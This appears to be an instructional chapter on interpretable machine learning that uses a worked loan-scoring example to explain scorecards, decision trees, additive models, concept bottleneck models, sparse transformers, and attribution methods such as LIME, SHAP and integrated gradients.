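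Profiling therefore relies on programs that count languages, sources, dates and duplicates, and on classifiers that estimate properties such as toxicity, sometimes wrongly. Missing data are also harder to notice. If a quality filter removes 5% of the pages in one dialect and 30% in another, it creates the same kind of imbalance as in the savings field, but leaves no blank cells. Developers can detect this only by counting the pages in each dialect before and after filtering.

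In the first phase of training, a language model usually learns to predict the next piece of text, so the text supplies its own labels. A common misconception is therefore a correct label wherever it appears in the text. Checking the labels means asking whether what people wrote online is a good stand-in for what the developer wants the model to write.

Developers can still find prototypes and criticisms once a program has converted each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. But comparing every pair among a billion documents would take about a billion times a billion similarity calculations, so developers have to use samples or approximations. Interpretable features are mostly unavailable, because the model receives fragments of words instead of named columns such as income.

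More varied collections need more detailed documentation. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined a dataset of extreme speech from four countries whose data statement was otherwise exemplary. Agreement between annotators on the Kenyan part was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Readers could not have learned this from the data statement, which described the collection only as a whole. It is just as important to record any overlap with test questions, since a model may score well on a test only because the answers were in its training data. Developers can search for this overlap before training, but they need the trained model to trace a particular output back to training documents.

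## Choosing and training a model that people can read

Once the lender has repaired its records, it has to choose the form of the model, such as a weighted sum or a decision tree. A developer who wants a readable model picks a form that people can follow and limits its size. Pastor gives the examples of limiting the number of end points in a tree and the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Any limit rules out some models, possibly including the most accurate one.

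### Linear models and scorecards

For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, the usual linear model is logistic regression. Its weighted sum of features, plus a constant, is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of repayment. To keep only a few features, the developer can have the training procedure minimise

error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights. A weight then has to reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and training sets the weights that fail to do so to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features. Developers usually try several values and compare the results on cases they have held back from training.

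A scorecard is a linear model with whole-number points, which staff can add up without a computer. The simplest way to make one is to round the weights of a logistic regression, but small weights can round to zero. For example, weights of 1.3, 0.4 and 0.4 become 1, 0 and 0, so the card leaves out two features whose weights total 0.8. Multiplying the weights by ten before rounding avoids the problem but gives larger numbers. Other methods search directly among whole-number cards, which takes more computing time.

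The loan formula is almost a scorecard, apart from the term 20·I·S. Suppose the lender had to do without that term. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error is

score = 15 + 40·I + 30·S − 10·D

Every score is now wrong by 5 points. For example, an applicant with a high income, savings and no existing loan gets 85 instead of 90, and one with none of these advantages gets 15 instead of 20. With the threshold at 60, all eight decisions stay the same. But the card gives 40 points for a high income regardless of savings, while the original formula gives 30 to people without savings and 50 to people with them.

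In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2021) count a linear model as simulatable only if people can read its features and there are few interactions between them. Even a short model can mislead, though. If almost everyone with savings also owns a home, the penalty tends to keep only one of the two features, and may keep the other if the sample changes slightly. A feature missing from the model may therefore still be related to repayment.

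### Decision trees and rule lists

Most software grows a decision tree one question at a time. It tries every available question on the training cases, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeats this within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different outcomes. It equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of approvals in the group.

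With one applicant of each of the eight kinds, two of the eight get a loan, so the impurity is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. A question about income produces one group with two approvals out of four, where the impurity is 0.5, and another with no approvals, where it is 0. The average falls to 0.25. A question about savings gives the same average, while a question about the existing loan leaves it at 0.375. If the software picks income, a question about savings then separates the high-income group perfectly, and the tree is complete with two questions and three end points.

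A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Here one rule is enough: if the applicant has a high income and savings, approve; otherwise refuse. To train a rule list, an algorithm searches combinations of candidate rules, usually with a penalty for each rule to keep the list short.

This tree correctly leaves out the existing loan, which never changes a decision. A tree that reproduced the scores would need eight end points, one for each kind of applicant, whereas the formula needs only five numbers. Trees are poorly suited to effects that add up, though they work well for sharp combinations of conditions.

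Growing a tree one question at a time also makes it unstable. Income and savings tied for the top position, so a single extra record could put either one first, giving the lender a tree that looks different but makes the same decisions. The procedure can miss patterns too. If a lender approved people with either a high income or high savings but not both, neither question would reduce the impurity on its own, and the software might stop before making any split. Some algorithms search over whole trees to avoid this, but they need much more computation.

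Long rule lists are harder to read than they look. The tenth rule applies only to people who match none of the first nine, so a reader has to keep nine conditions in mind to know whom it covers.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Income might raise the score steeply up to 40,000 and hardly at all above that, which a single weight cannot express. With terms for pairs of features, the model has the form

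g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, called its shape function, and each fᵢⱼ is a table for two features. The link function g connects the sum to the outcome. For a probability it is the log-odds, and for the loan score it does nothing. People can read a shape function as a graph and a pair term as a grid of colours. The form excludes combinations of three or more features, which would be hard to draw.

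The loan formula is a small model of this kind, with three single-feature terms and one pair term, 20·I·S. Because of the pair term, a high income is worth 30 points to some applicants and 50 to others.

The best-known method for training such models is the explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a software library of that name. Boosting means building a model from many small corrections. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, give the training loop for the single-feature terms:

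1. Sort the values of each numerical feature into bins with about the same number of cases, and set every shape function to zero.
2. Compute each case's residual, the known outcome minus the current prediction.
3. Fit a very small decision tree to the residuals, using the first feature only.
4. Multiply the tree's outputs by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add them to that feature's shape function.
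5. Update the residuals and do the same for the next feature, until every feature has had a turn.
6. Repeat the whole cycle, for example 300 times.

Because each tree uses one feature, the hundreds of trees for that feature add up to a single table with one value per bin. To make a prediction, the software looks up one value in each table and adds them. InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine* explains that the slow learning rate and fixed rotation are meant to keep the order of the features from mattering. At a full learning rate, the model would attribute the shared effect of two correlated features entirely to the one it trained on first.

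If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, training on the loan scores can start from the average score of 45. High-income applicants average 65, which is 20 higher, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first cycle adds 2 points for a high income and subtracts 2 for its absence. It then adds 1.5 for savings and subtracts 1.5 for having none, and subtracts 0.5 for an existing loan and adds 0.5 for having none. In the second cycle, the average residual for high-income applicants has fallen to 18, so a high income gains another 1.8 points. After 50 cycles the income term has reached ±19.9, and it settles at ±20.

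At that point the model is the same as the earlier scorecard, with every score wrong by 5. The method then looks for pairs of features that explain the residuals. The residuals are +5 for applicants who have both a high income and savings, or neither, and −5 for everyone else, so the pair of income and savings explains all the remaining error. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which an algorithm called FAST selects the pairs and a further round of training includes them.

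The finished model gives the same scores as the original formula, but its terms have different values. Its income term is worth 40 points, and the pair term adds or subtracts 10 depending on savings. The division between single terms and pair terms is partly a convention, and someone who looks only at the income graph will get the wrong figure for every applicant. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the library stopped using the pure rotation by default in February 2024. The new default can improve accuracy but may change the graphs, so an auditor who compares two versions of a model should check the settings of both.

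Additive models become hard to read as the number of terms grows. Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained one to predict hospital readmission, using data on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). It had 4,456 terms, too many to examine, so they looked at the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%. The four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, six and three months. These overlapping counts largely measure the same thing. Each raises the log-odds by 0.21 to 0.31, and together they triple the odds, so a reader who took them one at a time would underestimate the importance of earlier stays. Sorting the terms by contribution makes single predictions readable, but a harmful term that affects few patients could still go unnoticed among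 the rest.

### What doctors saw in the pneumonia model

The strongest practical case for readable models comes from the pneumonia data mentioned earlier. In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

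Another of the methods, which learned if-then rules, revealed the misleading pattern about asthma. One of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care and therefore looked safe. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

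Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, since these patients may also get earlier care and more of it. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a later talk, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody had seen it because the rule learner happened to produce no rule about chest pain.

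Doctors can repair the additive model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term does not shift the average prediction, because the training method centres every term on zero. If doctors redraw it, they have to estimate its size, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The repaired model is safer, but it will probably do slightly worse on the test data, because the asthma patients in the test set received the same special care.

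Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the original model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get. The model needs repair only before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The graphs also showed a problem with the records. Ninety-one per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had apparently coded every normal heart rate as 0. Profiling the data could have shown this before training, but the researchers found it after noticing the odd shape of the heart-rate curve.

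The model shows patterns but does not explain them. Its risk curve jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement and changes in insurance as reasons for the first jump and different treatment by doctors as a reason for the second, though they say the second may be an artefact. They warn against interpreting any of the curves as causal, because each curve, like a weight in a linear model, depends on what else is in the model.

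### Networks that predict through named concepts

The models so far need features that mean something to people. A pixel or a single letter does not, so readable models of images and text have to produce meaningful quantities before they can use them. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this in two steps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

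x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

where x is the input, c a list of concepts with names, and y the prediction. The function φ is a neural network, and ψ can be as simple as a weighted sum. Training needs the correct concepts as well as the correct outcome for each case, and it minimises two losses together:

loss = prediction loss(ψ(φ(x)), y) + λ · concept loss(φ(x), c)

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the prediction. Developers can also train the two parts separately.

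Suppose the lender receives scanned bank statements instead of a form. A network takes the scans as input and outputs three concepts (high income, savings and existing loan), which the loan formula turns into a score. One applicant has a high income, savings and no loan, but the network misses the savings account, so the applicant gets 50 points and is refused. A loan officer who compares the concepts with the statement can change savings from 0 to 1, which raises the score to 90. The main practical advantage of the design is that people can make such corrections. The officer still can't tell why the network missed the account, because the step from scans to concepts remains a black box.

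Labelling the concepts in every training case is expensive, and a fixed list always leaves something out. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards useful information that the listed concepts do not cover. Hybrid models therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that feed into the prediction alongside the concepts. This improves accuracy, but part of each prediction then depends on numbers that people cannot interpret. CB-LLM, a language model of this type, has an extra training step to remove concept-related information from the side channel, so that this information reaches the prediction through the named concepts.

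Information can also leak through the concepts. A network usually outputs a value such as 0.93 rather than yes or no, and when both parts train together, the decimals can carry other information. If the network gives savers in one district 0.99 and savers in another 0.91, the loan formula turns the difference into 3.2 points for people with a high income. The lender sees two applicants with savings and does not notice that the district has affected their scores. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the second step prevents this leak, but again makes the model somewhat less accurate.

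### Training a model on people's reasons

Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) adds explanations to the training data without changing the model's structure. Each past case includes its features, the correct decision and an explanation written or chosen by a person. In the simplest version, the developer combines the decision and explanation into one label, such as "refused: income too low", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict it. The system then outputs both a decision and an explanation for each new case.

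The explanations are in language that staff already use, and the method works with almost any type of model. But Pastor notes that someone has to write a reason for every training case, and that the results may show what people expect instead of how the model reached its prediction. Suppose staff at the lender have always written "existing loan" when refusing applicants like the one who scores 10. The model will learn to repeat this unfaithful reason, and a test would count it as correct because it matches what the staff wrote.

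TED's training does not require the predicted reason to play a part in the decision. TED therefore suits an organisation that wants its staff's reasons applied consistently and has somebody check those reasons against the rules. It is a poor choice for a developer who wants to find out what the model does.

### Language models designed to be readable

A large language model is a transformer, a neural network that processes text as a sequence of word fragments called tokens. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight, or connection strength, is nonzero, so each internal unit affects thousands of others. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose weights are almost all zero. They started with a full network and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each table of weights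 and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

The models learned from Python code. To test how readable they were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they replaced the activity of every other unit with its average. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error at predicting code.

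The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the quotation should close. The model still does the task when only this circuit is active, and it does much worse when the researchers disable the circuit and leave the rest of the model active.

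The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. The model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a circuit.

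Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit uses only six internal channels, but 283 connections link these to the rest of the network. It would be difficult to find without knowing the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one by one, far more than in an ordinary model.

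Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a much larger concept bottleneck model. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. They built a separate program to label over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. The score for each token that Steerling might produce is the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. A user can see which concepts raised the score and turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

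After the main training, about 88% of the output went through the concept part of the model. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person can read. The match between the named concepts and the tokens they promote scored 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Average on seven tests, before instruction training | Average on six tests, after instruction training |
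|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts on performance from the effect of less training. After instruction training, in which a model learns to answer requests, Steerling is about 20 points behind the three strongest models in the table. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

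A better test is to train the same model with and without the concept part. Madsen and colleagues did this at four levels of computing power and concluded that the concepts add a small amount of error that does not grow with scale. However, the fitted curves are very uncertain. For the type of model behind Steerling, the 90% interval for the lowest error that unlimited training could reach runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. Steerling's error was 2.72, while the curve had predicted 2.61. The results make it less likely that the added error grows steeply at this size, but they do not show what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

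### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She rejected the common view, stated in Pastor's slides, that interpretable models typically perform worse. She argued that a separate method's explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, and users don't know which. If the explanation always matched the black box, it would be an equivalent model that people could use directly. She added that black boxes often perform no better when the data are tables of meaningful features. Developers who can read a model also notice faults in the data, and correcting those can improve accuracy more than a complicated algorithm would.

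Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

Her argument about explanations is too strong in one respect, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, the lender can say that the applicant with 10 points would still have been refused without the existing loan. That is exactly true, and the lender can confirm it by running the model once more, without describing the rest of the model. The argument works better against methods that claim to summarise a whole model, such as surrogate models.

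To explain why accurate readable models should exist at all, Rudin and others use the idea of a Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a small tolerance ε, it contains every model f whose error is almost as low as the lowest possible:

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

If many different models fit about equally well, there is a good chance that a simple one is among them. Madsen and colleagues cite 2022 work by Semenova and colleagues, which found that these sets of models are large in practice and contain very different structures. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset or that a search will find it.

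The loan example has its own small Rashomon set. The original formula, the scorecard without the pair term and the tree with two questions make the same eight decisions, so records of decisions alone can't show which is best. But an existing loan lowers the score by 10 points in the formula and the scorecard, and does not appear in the tree. Madsen and colleagues use this kind of disagreement to argue against explanations of black boxes, citing findings that models with nearly identical accuracy can give the same feature opposite effects, and that advice to an applicant based on one model may fail under another. The same problem applies to readable models. A reader of the tree learns how it makes decisions, but needs other evidence to conclude anything about borrowers in general.

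Measurements on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods by AUC on their two medical tasks.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and boosted trees both combine many decision trees and count as black boxes. The additive model with pairs beats both on pneumonia and nearly matches the boosted trees on readmission. The pneumonia test set contained only about 470 deaths, if deaths were as common there as in the whole dataset, so differences of a few thousandths could be chance. Logistic regression is more clearly behind the additive models. A lender that used only straight lines would lose accuracy that it could have kept by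 using curves, which are still readable.

Nori and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested explainable boosting machines on eight datasets from areas such as finance, housing and medicine. LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, was more accurate in over half of their ordinary experiments. Several of the researchers helped to develop explainable boosting machines, so they had little reason to exaggerate LightGBM's advantage. But the explainable boosting machines were more accurate in all 40 settings when the models were trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. At one moderate level of privacy, their average AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for boosted trees. Nori and colleagues think the simple training loop helps because it can choose the structure of each tree without looking at the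 data, and so needs less noise. A restriction that makes a model readable can therefore also make it more accurate when data are noisy or scarce.

Readable models are harder to build for images and text than for tables. A readable formula needs a few inputs that each mean something, but a photograph has millions of pixels that mean something only together. The drawbacks measured for language models are correspondingly larger. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which aim for readable mathematics by replacing weights with curves that people can plot, often train slowly and perform worse than ordinary networks as they grow, according to a 2025 study cited by Gao, Meng and colleagues. Rudin's claim about accuracy is well supported for tables with meaningful columns, but the evidence so far is against extending it to general-purpose language models.

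### Measuring the gap and deciding what it is worth

A lender can measure the difference on its own data by training both kinds of model, without settling the general dispute. It should first decide who has to read the model and how large it may be, for example at most ten features for a loan officer. It should also choose a measure of success that reflects its costs, because a wrongly approved loan may cost far more than a wrongly refused one. It should put equal effort into tuning both models, because comparing a carefully tuned black box with a first attempt at a scorecard would exaggerate the gap.

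The lender then compares the models on the same held-back applicants. Suppose the models disagree about 200 of 5,000 applicants, and the black box is right about 110 of these and the readable model about 90. The gap is 20 applicants, or 0.4 percentage points. If the models were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about 14, the square root of 200, so this result is weak evidence that the black box is better. Repeating the comparison with different divisions of the data shows how stable the gap is. Nori and colleagues used 25 random divisions in each of their experiments.

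If a gap remains, the 110 cases that only the black box got right are worth reading. They may share something, such as a combination of two features that the readable model lacks. Adding a term for that pair or a better feature often closes part of the gap. The lender should then confirm the improvement on applicants it has not yet looked at.

The same cases may also show that the advantage is false. A black box trained on the lender's faulty records could gain accuracy from the value "not recorded", which appears mostly for members of group B. A network trained on the pneumonia data gains accuracy from the asthma pattern. The test data contain the same patterns, so using them raises the model's test score. Some of a measured gap in accuracy may therefore come from patterns that nobody should want a model to use.

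The remaining accuracy gap can be expressed in money or harm. With 10,000 applications a year, a gap of 0.4 percentage points means 40 more wrong decisions. If 30 of them are bad loans that lose 3,000 each and 10 are refusals that lose 500 each in profit, the readable model costs the lender 95,000 a year. The lender can compare this with what it would spend on explaining the black box and checking that the explanations are faithful, and what it would lose to faults that stay hidden because nobody can read the model. A lender with a few thousand small loans will usually do better with the readable model. A hospital whose image classifier finds many more tumours than any readable alternative has good reason to accept a black box, but it then needs methods that explain a model after training.

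## Attributing one prediction to its inputs

In a Towards Data Science article on post-modelling explainability, Khaleghi asks four questions about any method that explains a trained model: what it explains, what it treats as driving that result, what form the explanation takes and how it is computed. Attribution methods treat the input features as the drivers and give each feature a number. Users must still choose what to explain and how to compute the numbers, and both choices can change the explanation. In the loan model, for example, the existing loan affects the score but never changes a decision, so it belongs in an explanation of the score but not in an explanation of the refusal.

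Some methods only send inputs to the model and record the outputs, so an auditor can use them on any kind of model, even one behind a lender's website. Others need the model's internals, such as the branches of its decision trees or a neural network's gradients. These methods are often much faster, but only someone with a copy of the model can use them.

Suppose the lender hides its formula but lets an analyst submit invented applications and see the scores. An approved applicant with a high income, savings and no existing loan scores 90. Another applicant, with an existing loan but no high income or savings, scores 10, and the analyst wants to know why. The obvious experiment is to change one feature of the approved applicant at a time. Removing the high income lowers the score to 40, a change of −50. Removing the savings lowers it to 50 (−40), and adding an existing loan lowers it to 80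 (−10).

These changes add up to −100, but the gap is −80. The approved applicant gets a 20-point bonus for having both a high income and savings. Losing either one removes the whole bonus, so the sum counts that loss twice. Starting from the refused applicant gives +30, +20 and +10, a total of 60, because no single change earns the bonus. Each figure is correct for one change from one starting point, but readers can't add the figures to get the gap.

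### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a small linear surrogate model to the black box's behaviour near one case:

1. Describe the case in parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Create many variants of the case by removing randomly chosen parts.
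3. Record the model's prediction for each variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with a limited number of features to the weighted predictions, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the black box, x the original case, z a variant and D the distance between them. Ω penalizes complexity, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

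For the loan model, a variant is an applicant with some features flipped, and D² can be the number of flipped features. If σ is very small, only the refused applicant and the three variants with one flipped feature matter. The refused applicant scores 10 and the variants score 40, 30 and 20, so the fit gives 30 points for a high income, 20 for savings and 10 for having no existing loan. A larger σ gives different values.

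| Weight of a variant | High income | Savings | No existing loan | Fitted score of the applicant (true score 10) | Fitted score with a high income and savings added (true score 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero beyond one change | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Halves with each change | 36.7 | 26.7 | 10 | 7.8 | 71.1 |
| Equal for all variants | 40 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 75 |

The first row shows how many points each change would add on its own. It is unreliable for two changes together, since it predicts 60 where the true score is 80. The predicted decision is right only because the threshold happens to be 60. The other rows describe an average over a wider neighbourhood and are slightly wrong even about the applicant's own score.

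If the lender revealed only its decisions, the narrow fit would assign zero to every feature, because all three neighbours are refused too. Those zeros would be faithful, since no single change would change the decision, but the applicant would learn nothing about which changes to combine.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear fit may fail where the model curves sharply, and suggest measuring the fit's error on the variants. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can show. An explanation in terms of image patches, for example, cannot show that a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint.

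LIME is more reliable for detecting that a model uses something it should not. The LIME paper describes a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even if the weights are inexact, a developer can see from them that the model will fail on posts from elsewhere.

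### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his method to predictions under the name SHAP, treating features as players. Others had already used Shapley values to explain predictions, but SHAP made the approach popular.

The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features, one at a time, to their values in the case being explained. Each feature is credited with the change in score when it is switched. Because this change depends on the order of the switches, the method averages over all possible orders. Three features have six orders, but in the loan example the changes depend only on whether income is switched before savings.

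| Order | Income | Savings | Existing loan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before savings (three orders) | −50 | −20 | −10 | −80 |
| Savings before income (three orders) | −30 | −40 | −10 | −80 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −40 | −30 | −10 | −80 |

The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the values of the case and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

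Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction for the case and the baseline prediction. Two features that always have the same effect must get equal amounts, and a feature that never has an effect must get zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution must be the sum of its attributions in those two models.

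*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines why no other formula satisfies the axioms. Any pattern of scores can be written as a sum of terms, each of which applies only when all the features in a certain group have changed. The axioms require each term to be divided equally among the features in its group. In the loan example, the terms are −50 for losing the high income, −40 for losing savings, −10 for the existing loan and +20 for losing both income and savings, which corrects the double counting. Half of the +20 goes to income and half to savings, giving −40 and −30. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and someone who rejects it has to give up one of the axioms.

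An analyst can therefore say that income accounts for 40 of the 80 missing points under an even-handed rule. But a high income would not necessarily bring this applicant 40 points, because its effect depends on savings. The Shapley values also depend on which output the analyst explains. If the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, they are −½ for income, −½ for savings and 0 for the existing loan.

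### Calculating Shapley values at a reasonable cost

Exact calculation requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ sets of its d features. That means eight outputs for the loan model, but Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible above about 20 features. The simplest approximation is to average over randomly drawn feature orders. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

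Kernel SHAP, one of the methods that Lundberg and Lee proposed, replaces LIME's distance-based weights. A variant with k of the d features switched to the values of the case gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the linear fit to match the baseline and the case exactly. In the loan example, the fit has to give 90 and 10 for these two, and the other six variants each have a weight of ⅓. The coefficients are then −40, −30 and −10, the Shapley values. With many features, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the variants and gets an approximation.

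Developers had long known that sampling works better when each set of features is paired with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) explained this in *PolySHAP* by proving that paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a richer fit that includes a term for every pair of features, without the work of fitting those terms. The loan example shows a similar effect. The order income, savings, loan gives −50, −20 and −10, and the reverse order gives −30, −40 and −10. The average of these two orders is already exact.

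PolySHAP fits the extra terms, then divides each one equally among the features in it. This improved accuracy in the researchers' tests, but it requires more model outputs. 50 features have 1,225 pairs, so fitting a term for every feature and every pair takes more than 1,275 outputs. Including larger combinations takes many more.

For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the branches to compute exact Shapley values. Its running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of end points per tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 end points and five levels each, T·L·D² is 800,000, regardless of the number of features in the data.

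### Integrated gradients

Images can have thousands or millions of inputs, so even sampled Shapley values take a lot of computation. For neural networks, a faster starting point is the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each input changes slightly. However, the gradient at the case being explained can miss important features. If a score rises with income up to 40,000 and then levels off, the gradient with respect to income is zero for someone earning 60,000, although a person with no income would score much lower.

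Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. To use it on the loan formula, let the features take values between 0 and 1. On the way from the approved applicant to the refused one, the slope for income falls steadily from 50 to 30, with an average of 40. Income changes by −1, so its attribution is −40. The average slope for savings is 30, which gives −30, and the existing loan gets −10.

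Integrated gradients agree with Shapley values here, but not for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight line from the baseline, the first input is always the smaller, so it gets the whole output of 1. Under Shapley's rule each input gets ½, because raising either one alone from zero has no effect and the credit goes to whichever is raised second. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". An engineer looking for the bottleneck would want the first result, while someone dividing credit between two necessary contributions might want the second.

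Integrated gradients also satisfy a set of axioms. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the case and the baseline, and two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same attributions. DeepLIFT does not guarantee the second property, so its attributions can depend on how the network is built. Integrated gradients follow a straight line from baseline to case, and no other single-path method always gives interchangeable inputs equal attributions.

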